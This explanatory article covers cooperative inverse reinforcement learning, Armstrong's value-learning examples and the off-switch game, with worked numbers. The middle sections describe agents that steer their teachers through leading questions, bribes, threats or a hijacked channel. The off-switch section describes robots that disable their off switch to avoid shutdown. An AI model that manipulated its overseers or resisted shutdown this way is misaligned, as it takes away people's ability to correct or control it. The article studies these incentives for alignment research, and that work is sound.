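# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of fixed human preferences

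## What problem was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning meant to solve?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Berkeley introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. That problem is how to get an autonomous system to pursue what people value when nobody can write those values down in full. Researchers also call the model an assistance game, and they still study it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for instance, gives efficient learning methods for a variant in which the human and assistant interact repeatedly.

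Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was meant to address the old problem of misstated objectives, in which a machine does what its reward specifies but not what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Similarly, a household robot that earned a point for every cup of coffee it poured would keep pouring after its owner had had enough. She could add rules by hand, such as a limit of two cups or no coffee at midnight, but each rule would help only until the robot met a case she had left out. The Berkeley group wanted a machine that learns what its owner values while working with her.

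### Rewards, policies and beliefs

The usual model for a task like making breakfast is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the standard components. An MDP has a set of states, such as the possible conditions of the kitchen, and a set of actions, such as grinding beans or pouring. Transition probabilities give the odds of each next state, given the present state and action; "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those odds. A reward function assigns a number to each pairing of state and action, and a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

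A policy is a rule that lays down what to do in each state, or with what probability to do each thing. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

If β is 0.9 per minute, a cup of coffee worth 10 now is worth 9 a minute from now and 8.1 a minute after that, so the robot earns more reward by delivering it sooner. Reinforcement learning finds good policies by trial and error, but someone must supply the reward function. This is easy in chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust take from the earlier literature.

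An ordinary MDP assumes that the robot can see everything relevant about the present state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) something stays hidden, and the robot has to act on probabilities. Suppose it does not know whether its owner prefers coffee or tea. Its prior, the probabilities it starts with, is 50–50. It then sees her reach for the coffee tin, which a coffee drinker does on 80% of mornings and a tea drinker, who sometimes has guests, on 20%. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probabilities after the observation:

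(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

In a POMDP, some actions are worth taking only for the information they provide. Suppose the right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, and asking her which she wants subtracts 1 point because it interrupts her reading. If the robot considers both drinks equally likely, guessing yields 5 points on average and asking yields 9. If it is 80% sure she wants coffee, it should still ask, because guessing yields only 8. At 95%, guessing yields 9.5, so it should make the coffee without asking.

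### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, framed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The household robot watches its owner's breakfasts for a few weeks and looks for a reward function that would make them the owner's best possible choices.

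It could also copy her movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) uses a driving example to show why inferring the reward can be better. A machine that has only learned to turn right at a certain junction won't know what to do at one the expert driver never visited, but a machine that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route. In the kitchen, copying fails if someone moves the coffee tin. Inferring the reward also works at scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

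Ng and Russell stressed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the trivial case, a function that gives zero reward for everything makes every policy optimal. But an owner who drinks coffee at seven each morning may also like the taste, need the caffeine or enjoy holding a warm mug. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, while other researchers prefer the function that fits the behaviour and assumes the least beyond it. The ambiguity does little harm if a robot only has to repeat the same job in the same kitchen. Gammelli and colleagues set out a proof that if a learner's policy produces nearly the same average amounts of whatever the reward depends on (heat, taste, waiting time) as the demonstrator's, it earns nearly the same reward, even if the learner has inferred the wrong reward function. The proof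 assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of such features, and it doesn't help when the coffee runs out and the robot must choose between decaf and strong tea.

### Why watching is not enough

All this suggests a simple approach to alignment in which a robot observes people, infers their reward function and then acts on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in this approach.

One problem with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. If its owner's morning behaviour showed that she wanted coffee, the robot would learn to want coffee too, when she wanted it to fetch coffee for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this flaw as easily fixed. They give the robot a fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is.

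The other, deeper flaw is that standard IRL assumes the person is performing the task efficiently, as if no robot existed. Watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. On an ordinary morning, the owner doesn't open the cupboard with the backup supplies or leave the pot on the heating plate too long, so a robot that only watches her learns nothing about either. She could teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare beans are, even if this delayed breakfast. The robot could also ask what the steam button does and practise making coffee, even if its first attempts were bad. Standard IRL doesn't account for any of this behaviour. Worse, if she did show the robot the spare beans, and it assumed that every demonstration was efficient, it would have to conclude that she likes visiting the back cupboard.

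A small simulation by the Berkeley group shows the drawback of learning only from expert behaviour. A demonstrator moved across a grid on which some squares carried more reward than others. When the demonstrator acted as an expert, maximising its own reward, the robot learned where the best spot was and little else. When the demonstrator tried to teach, it passed through several areas of high reward, and the robot ended up with a better estimate of the whole map. This was one toy problem with a simulated human, but the reason for the result is general. A person who knows that a robot is learning from her can do better than act as though she were alone. The 2016 model therefore puts the person and the robot in one game and scores both by the person's reward function.

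### Learners that steer their teachers

A robot of this kind is unsure of its objective and gets its information about it from a person. Some years before CIRL, researchers worried about very capable AI had noticed that such a learner might have a reason to interfere with its own lessons. They called the process value learning or value loading. Dewey, in *Value loading*, states the rule by which the learner chooses. It picks the action a that maximises

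Σ_w p(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) p(C(u) | w)

Here e is the evidence so far, and w is a possible world, meaning a whole course of events, including what the agent does and hears. Each u is a candidate utility function, which scores entire worlds the way a reward function scores single steps. C(u) is the claim that u is the correct one. The agent scores each world by every candidate, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct in that world, and weights the total by how likely the action makes that world. The last term, p(C(u) | w), entirely determines how the agent learns values. For example, if the agent trusts its programmers completely, p(C(u) | w) is 1 in a world where they have endorsed u.

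In a 2012 blog post, *Cake, or death!*, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed what can go wrong. An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. One assigns a point for each cake the agent gives someone, and the other assigns a point for each death it causes. The agent can produce one cake or three deaths. It can first ask its programmer, without penalty, which function is correct, and it will treat the answer as conclusive.

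Suppose first that the agent judges its future actions by its present, divided values. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, rather than bake one cake, which it values at 0.5. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one cake (worth 0.5 by its present values) or hearing "death" and causing three deaths (worth 1.5), for an average of 1. It therefore causes the deaths without asking. Armstrong calls this the naive problem, and Dewey's rule removes it by scoring each outcome with the values the agent will hold in that world. A cake after the answer "cake" now counts as 1, and three deaths after "death" count as 3. Asking is then worth 2 on average, more than the 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

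The repaired agent still fails if it can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will reply "cake". If it asks, it will certainly make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its credence stays at 50–50, and three deaths have an expected value of 1.5, so it avoids the question. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adds the opposite case, in which the agent could make three cakes or only one death. It would then scheme to have someone confirm "cake", because confirmation would raise its expected score from 1.5 to 3, and it would give up anything less than 1.5 points to get it.

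The breakfast robot can fail in the same way, though the stakes are lower. Suppose it has time to make one pot of coffee or three pots of tea, and scores a point for each pot of the right drink, which is whichever one its owner names when asked. If it expects her to say "coffee", it does best to make tea without asking. It does better still if it can get her to say "tea". If she would answer "coffee" to an honest question but "tea" to "You wouldn't mind tea today, would you?", the leading question earns the robot three points instead of one.

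Armstrong lists other ways to influence a teacher. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, word the question ambiguously, offer bribes, make threats, or take over the communication channel and answer its own question. In another post, *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014), he points out that the agent might also adjust its own updating, perhaps just by choosing the order in which it processes evidence, and that programmers would find this hard to detect. His *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) gives an extreme example (corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction). The world contains 100 people called Harry, who answer "cake", and one Gertrude, who answers "death". The agent decides whom to ask, but before asking, it also creates the next 1,000 people, in whatever mix of Harrys and Gertrudes it chooses.

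Armstrong's first remedy borrows a property of ordinary evidence-based learning. Before the breakfast robot sees its owner reach for anything, it knows that its credence in coffee will soon be either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The average is 0.5, which is its current credence. Watching the owner can change that credence, but the robot can't expect it to rise or fall on average. Armstrong wants the same to hold for values, so that no action changes the probability the agent expects to end up assigning to any utility function. An agent that is sure the reply will be "cake" but stays at 50–50 until it asks breaks this rule.

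The rule turns out to be too weak. In Armstrong's 2015 paper, the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will learn which is easier to make before it acts. It expects 1.5 points, because it will make the easier thing and has even odds of that being the moral option. Suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the moral option is the harder one. Its credence that cake is the moral option stays at 0.5, as the rule requires, but its expected score drops to 1, so it avoids the source. Armstrong therefore also requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact. He admits that he does not know how to design such an agent, and that the stronger requirement may be too strict to be useful.

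He also tried a more direct method, which adjusts the agent's reward whenever its values change, so that it neither gains nor loses by the change. This removes the agent's motive to steer, but it also makes the agent indifferent to learning and willing to sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. A breakfast robot built this way would not push its owner towards tea, but it would also have no reason to ask her what she drinks.

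A commenter on the original post suggested a different diagnosis. If a "possible world" includes what the programmer would say if asked, whether or not anyone asks, then an agent that can predict the answer "cake" already knows that cake is right and gains nothing from silence. On this view, the problem arises only when the programmer's answer creates the correct values rather than reporting them. Armstrong later compared the two cases to looking up what is right on a list the agent can edit and on a read-only list, and warned in *Reward function learning the value function* that a read-only list can easily become editable as an agent grows more powerful. Another post, *Value learners & wireheading*, proposes testing whether an agent would expect to gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. The tea-making robot would press it. CIRL makes the list read-only by assuming that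 the human's reward function is fixed before the robot's first move. This leaves open whether anyone can build a learner that has every reason to find out what its owner wants and no reason to change it.

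## How does the game between human and robot work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by listing its parts, with the superscripts H and R standing for the human and the robot:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | In the breakfast example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, which both players can see | How hot the water is, which tins are open, what time it is |
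| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Reaching for a tin; heating water, asking, pouring |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A kettle that someone has switched on will probably boil |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ; only the human sees the true one | "Prefers coffee" and "prefers tea" |
| R | The reward function, which turns a state, two actions and θ into a number | 10 for the right drink, 0 for the wrong one |
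| P₀ | The probability of each combination of starting state and θ | Cold water, and even odds of coffee or tea |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 (β in the formula for an ordinary MDP above) | A cup now is worth more than a cup later |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. In each round, the two players see the current state and choose their actions at the same time. The reward function gives both players the same reward. Each player then sees the other's action, and the next round starts in a new state drawn with the probabilities in T.

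On the breakfast robot's first morning, the draw might produce cold water and an owner who prefers coffee. She reaches for the coffee tin while the robot switches on the kettle, which helps with either drink. Nobody has a drink yet, so both score 0. As before, her reach raises the robot's credence in coffee to 0.8, and asking a question is still worth losing a point. The robot asks in the second round and makes coffee in the third. Ignoring the discount, both players finish with 9 points.

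Although the robot receives the reward, its policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen. If it serves tea, it can't see a reward of 0 and deduce that the human wanted coffee. It has to learn about θ from the human's behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameters "static". θ has no time index, and T governs only the world state, so neither player's actions can alter θ. They assume this in the game's definition and do not derive it from anything about people. The owner's desire for coffee can still vary during the day, because the state can include the hour and the number of cups she has drunk, and θ can describe a taste for coffee that ends at noon. But the way her reward depends on the hour and the cups stays the same for the whole game.

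Both players also know the prior, so the robot starts with the correct odds. If it considers coffee and tea equally likely, the draw produces each of them half the time. The human also knows what the robot believes at the start. Since she sees everything it sees, she can work out what it believes later if she knows how it interprets her actions.

The human is a full player in this game. In the hidden-goal MDP, an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, a helper is also unsure of a person's goal, but the person is part of the environment and has no plans that involve the helper. A CIRL human can take the robot's ignorance into account when she plans. A robot that knows what she wants earns more reward for both of them, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game has no separate bonus for either. In a related problem from economics, an employer has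 to design wages around an employee's own desires. The CIRL robot has no desires of its own, so any conflict comes only from what it doesn't know about θ.

### From two players to one

Planning for two players who know different things is usually much harder than planning for one. The robot needs a belief about what the human wants, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about the human's belief, and so on. The general version of this problem, a decentralized POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

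CIRL games are easier because they contain only one private fact, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an imaginary coordinator, taken from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis's *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), that sees only what both players see. In the kitchen, the coordinator sees the kettle and the tins but doesn't know which drink the owner prefers. In each round it gives the robot an action, such as heating water, and gives the owner a rule, such as "reach for the coffee tin if you prefer coffee and the tea tin if you prefer tea". The owner then applies the rule to her own preference, θ.

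The coordinator is a single decision-maker that cannot observe θ, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP has |S| · |Θ| states, one for each combination of a world state and a possible value of θ. It is equivalent to the original game because the coordinator can issue instructions that reproduce any pair of policies the human and robot might follow, and the two players can carry out any of the coordinator's plans by working out its instructions for themselves.

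The best policy in a POMDP depends only on the current belief about what is hidden. Here both players see the world state, so only θ is hidden from the robot. This means there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its posterior over θ, and the human's depend on those two things and θ. If the owner reached for the coffee tin on Monday and turned down tea on Tuesday, the robot can forget both events once it has updated its posterior.

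The smaller problem can still be very hard, because each of the coordinator's moves includes a rule that gives the human's action for every possible value of θ. With |Aᴴ| actions and |Θ| possible values of θ, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| such rules. A human with four possible actions has 16 rules if there are two possible goals, and more than a million if there are ten.

The optimal pair of policies is also the best plan the two players could agree on before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan, and leave open how two independent players would arrive at compatible policies.

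### Paperclips and staples

A small game about office supplies shows why a human might depart from expert behaviour. It is an apprenticeship game, which has a learning phase and then a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. Here the human makes one move in the learning phase and the robot makes one in the deployment phase. θ can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

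In this setting, an expert picks whatever is worth most on her own turn and ignores what the robot will learn from it. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, all her options are worth the same, and she makes one of each.

The robot's best response to an expert is standard IRL. The robot works out which values of θ would explain her choice, then acts as though θ were their average, which is the best it can do once it can learn nothing more. If she makes two staples, θ could be anything below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, against 50 for making 50 of each, so the robot makes 90 staples. Likewise, if she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

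Now suppose θ is 0.49. A staple is worth 0.51 and a paperclip 0.49, so two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. The expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

The same comparison gives the full range of θ in which the sacrifice pays. Counting the robot's output together with her own, her options lead to these totals:

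- two staples: 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- one of each: 51 staples and 51 paperclips, worth 51
- two paperclips: 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). A human who takes the robot's learning into account therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between these two values, while an expert does so only at a single value of θ.

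When she adopts the new rule, the robot has no reason to change its responses. If she makes one of each, the robot can now infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still does best to make 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the average is now about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better choice than before. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. An expert paired with an IRL robot is not in equilibrium, because she would gain by teaching.

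Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. Write πᴱ for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. Then there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The inner br(πᴱ) is the IRL robot, and the outer br is the human's best response to that robot. One example is enough to prove a theorem of this form, and the office-supplies game provides it. Teaching gains very little in this game, though. θ falls in the interval only about 11% of the time, and the expected total, averaged over all values of θ, rises from 69 to about 69.3.

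It is risky to design a robot that assumes every user is an expert. In this example, the robot would see one paperclip and one staple and conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, when it might be 0.49 or 0.55. The mistake is harmless here because she wants 50 of each anyway. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly over those that earn the most reward, and they note that false assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

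### Expert and instructive demonstrations

Teaching made a much bigger difference in the group's navigation experiment, the source of the earlier grid example. For the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the middle. The robot then started from a random position and steered itself. The reward in each square was a weighted sum of features, which measured how close the square was to particular points on the map. Both players knew where the points were, but only the human knew θ, the list of weights. Each weight could be anything from −1 to 1, so being near a point could raise or lower the reward.

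The robot estimated θ by maximum-entropy IRL, which treats high-reward paths as more likely than low-reward ones but doesn't assume that the human always takes the best path. In one condition she behaved as an expert and collected as much reward as she could. In the other she chose an instructive path τ, the one that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) lists the total amount of each feature along the path, so φ(τ)·θ is the reward she collects. φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her weights. The robot infers θ by matching these totals, so she gives up some reward to bring her path closer to them. The number η sets how much she will give up. This rule is an approximation, because computing the ideal lesson would take too long.

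The researchers tested 500 randomly chosen values of θ with three features and with ten, and gave the expert and the teacher the same values. They measured regret, the reward the robot would have earned if it had known θ minus the reward it earned by acting on its estimate. With three features, average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3.

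Teaching also reduced the distance between the inferred and the true rewards. With three features, the distance fell from 9.7 to 1.0. With ten, it fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, even though regret fell by almost three-quarters. A robot can apparently learn to act well while still being wrong about much of what the human values.

A follow-up experiment used a number λ to vary how rational the robot expected the human to be. At λ = 0, the robot assumes that she moves at random, so it learns nothing about θ from her path. If λ is very large, the robot assumes that she always takes the best path. That also makes teaching harder, because many values of θ share the same best path and she cannot show the robot which of them is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, where the robot expected her to be good at the task but not perfect. In all of these tests, the simulated teacher knew which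 learning algorithm the robot was running, something few real users would know.

### Solving larger games

The 2016 reduction works only if both players are perfectly rational and have coordinated in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the perfect human with a noisily rational one, who usually chooses the better option and errs less often when more depends on the choice. She values each action by the reward she expects the team to earn, including the reward that comes from a better-informed robot. The robot takes this into account and interprets her actions as possible attempts to teach it.

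In one cooking game, a robot starts out believing that the human wants salad when she wants soup. She then waits when she could have added spinach. A standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) robot, which assumes that she acts as though it already knew the recipe, fails to correct its mistake. A robot that expects her to teach it concludes that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes and a fairly rational human, teams that reasoned this way cooked the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% with standard IRL. With a perfectly rational human, the figures were 100% and 71%. Expecting to be taught helped little when the human was very erratic, with figures of 29% and 24%.

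The solution still depends on a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button to tell a robot whether to pick up a blue or a red object. The obvious code is to press blue for the blue object, but pressing blue for the red object works just as well if both players expect it. Both codes are equilibria, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which one to use. People often settle on the obvious code, and Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need some account of how people do this.

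*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the rapid growth in the number of rules for the human. Its planner works backwards from the end of the game, as many POMDP methods do, so at every step it already has the robot's planned response to each possible human action. Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate her best action for each possible θ directly and discard all the other rules. The number of moves to consider at each step falls from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ|, and the solution is still optimal. The method also works for an imperfect human, as long as her choices depend on how much each action is worth to her.

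In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the older exact method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four to six recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. This speed let the researchers study optimal play. In one game, the human wants either tomato soup or a sandwich. Her best first move is to start on the tomatoes if she wants soup and to do nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but both dishes use bread and meat, so starting on either ingredient could mislead the robot. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that real people teach robots this way in a pilot study, which they describe as very preliminary.

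These games were still small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier work had mostly used around ten possible values of θ or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

For some games there is a much shorter route. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the example of a human and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are in place and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, to which the robot initially gives probability b, and she puts her block at the side. An IRL robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time, because she could add her two kinds of block in either order. Its posterior for the wide shape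 is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, the posterior is one-third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had put her block on top, the robot would have put one at the side, again completing the tall shape. Whenever b is below one-third, the human cannot get the shape she wants, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Lazarski and Fisac's method adds one round of reasoning about teaching. A human who wanted the tall shape, and who knew that the robot was learning from her, would put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt about her goal. If she puts it at the side instead, the robot can infer that she wants the wide shape. The robot therefore learns the goal after one move, whatever its prior was, as long as it gave both shapes some chance. A human who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting with the top.

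The method finds an exactly optimal solution to any game in which every goal has its own identifying actions and the human loses no reward by using them. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. The office-supplies game doesn't qualify, because three actions can't identify every θ between 0 and 1, and at θ = 0.49 the human gives up 0.02 in reward to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the games in which one action fits several goals.

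All these methods keep θ fixed. In Fisac and colleagues' equations, the human's actions change the robot's belief about θ but never θ itself. Lazarski and Fisac draw θ once, from a prior that both players know. Malik and colleagues include a factor in the transition probabilities that equals 1 if the next θ is the same as the present one and 0 if it isn't, so the probability that the human's preferences change is zero, whatever the robot does.

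## Why would the robot seem to have no reason to manipulate the human?

To manipulate someone, in the sense that matters here, is to steer her choices, statements or preferences in a way she would not endorse, because doing so raises the robot's score. The argument that a CIRL robot has no reason to do this takes four steps:

1. The robot's reward depends on the human's true θ. What she says about θ earns the robot nothing by itself.
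2. The draw at the start of the game fixes θ, and nothing the robot does later can change it.
3. If the robot gets her to say something false about θ, each possible outcome is therefore worth exactly what it was worth before.
4. All the robot has done is spoil its own evidence about which outcome to aim for.

The tea-making robot described earlier could make one pot of coffee or three of tea. It earned a point for each pot of the drink its owner said she wanted, so it gained by asking a leading question that got her to say "tea". In a CIRL game it can still ask that question and get that answer, but its score depends on what she actually prefers, so three pots of tea earn nothing if she prefers coffee.

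Avoiding a question whose answer it can predict gains the robot nothing either, because it already has the evidence that the answer would provide.

People first made this argument informally. One version concerned wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Some thought CIRL would avoid this problem because the robot uses its observations only as evidence about the reward. *CIRL wireheading* describes this view and then disputes it.

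### Neutral and leading questions

Tea still looks attractive to this robot because it can make three pots of tea. Could it ask a question that would make it more confident, on average, that she wants tea? Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. If it asks "Coffee or tea?", 90% of people name the drink they prefer. If it asks "You wouldn't mind tea today, would you?", every tea drinker says "tea", but so do 80% of coffee drinkers.

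| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hearing "tea" | 50% | 90% |
| Credence in tea after hearing "tea" | 0.9 | 0.556 |
| Credence in tea after hearing "coffee" | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average credence in tea afterwards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The leading question makes the answer "tea" much more likely, but the robot knows this and gives the answer less weight. The two effects cancel exactly. Mathematicians call a quantity like the robot's credence a martingale, which means that its expected future value always equals its present value. If a is what the robot does and o is what it then observes, the proof takes one line:

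Σ_o P(o | a) P(θ | o, a) = Σ_o P(θ, o | a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ)

The first two steps are ordinary probability. The last one, P(θ | a) = P(θ), holds because the robot's action has no effect on θ, so the proof depends on the fixed-preference assumption. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls learning "uninfluenceable" if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does, and counts CIRL as an example. Armstrong had wanted to impose a similar condition on value learners as an extra rule, but a CIRL robot satisfies it without one.

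The robot's expected score is lower after a leading question than after a neutral one. If it asks nothing, it makes tea, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. After a neutral question, it makes whichever drink the human names, with an expected score of 0.9 for "coffee" and 2.7 for "tea", for an average of 1.8. After a leading question, it usually hears "tea" and makes tea, with an expected score of about 1.67. Occasionally it hears "coffee", which only a coffee drinker would say, and makes coffee, which scores 1. The average is 1.6. If every coffee drinker gave in to the leading question, the expected score would be 1.5, the same as not asking.

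All this is from the robot's own point of view. Suppose it mistakenly thinks that people answer the leading question as honestly as the neutral one. Someone who knew about the mistake would expect the robot's credence in tea to rise to 0.82. The robot would still expect it to average 0.5, so it would have no motive to prefer the leading question. But it could easily ask that question by accident and believe the answer.

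### The value of information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the theorem as

Σ_E p(E) max_f 𝔼[f | E] ≥ max_f 𝔼[f]

Here f is an action and E is a piece of evidence the agent might receive. The left-hand side is the average value of choosing after learning E, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. It gains whenever the evidence shows that another action is better.

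Information is "free" in the theorem's sense if asking for it doesn't reduce the robot's utility and learning it doesn't change the agent's options or utility function. Neth points out that an assistant's question might change what a person prefers, but sets that possibility aside. The theorem therefore relies on fixed preferences too.

Good's theorem also requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that advanced AI systems would meet either condition. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so real systems would have to approximate it, and an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes do better to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse it, because the evidence might be misleading. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem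 may even be false. On their view, the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

### The off-switch game

When a robot lets its owner veto its plans, what it does depends on the owner's answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist because, in Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Earlier work by Soares and colleagues had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

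In the game, the robot is considering some action a, which is worth U_a to the human. She knows U_a, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can do a immediately, bypassing her (for instance by disabling the switch). It can tell her that it would like to do a and wait, which the paper writes as w(a). Or it can switch itself off, written s. If it waits, she either switches it off or lets it proceed. Both players receive the same payoff:

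| Robot's choice | If she would switch it off | If she would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| w(a): propose a and wait | 0 | U_a |
| a: act at once | U_a | U_a |
| s: switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the breakfast robot is thinking of clearing out the back cupboard. It gives a probability of 0.7 that its owner would be pleased, which is worth 10, and 0.3 that it would throw away something she wanted, which is worth −20. Its options have these expected values:

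- act at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for her decision: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting beats the next best option by 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this difference the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off, and define it as

Δ = 𝔼[π(U_a) U_a] − max{𝔼[U_a], 0}

where π(U_a) is the probability that she lets the robot proceed. Their Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who lets it proceed if U_a is zero or more and stops it otherwise. In that case

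Δ = min{𝔼[U_a | U_a > 0] Pr(U_a > 0), 𝔼[−U_a | U_a < 0] Pr(U_a < 0)} ≥ 0

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is its advantage over acting at once. In the cupboard example they are 7 and 6, so Δ is 6. Waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

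The result depends on her choosing according to U_a. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would have an expected value of only 0.5. The robot would do better to disable the switch and clear the cupboard, which would have an expected value of 1.

The robot's incentive to ask the human shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth discusses Russell's example of an AI assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the hotel is worth 30 on average if she does. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the incentive to ask falls from 8 to 0.5.

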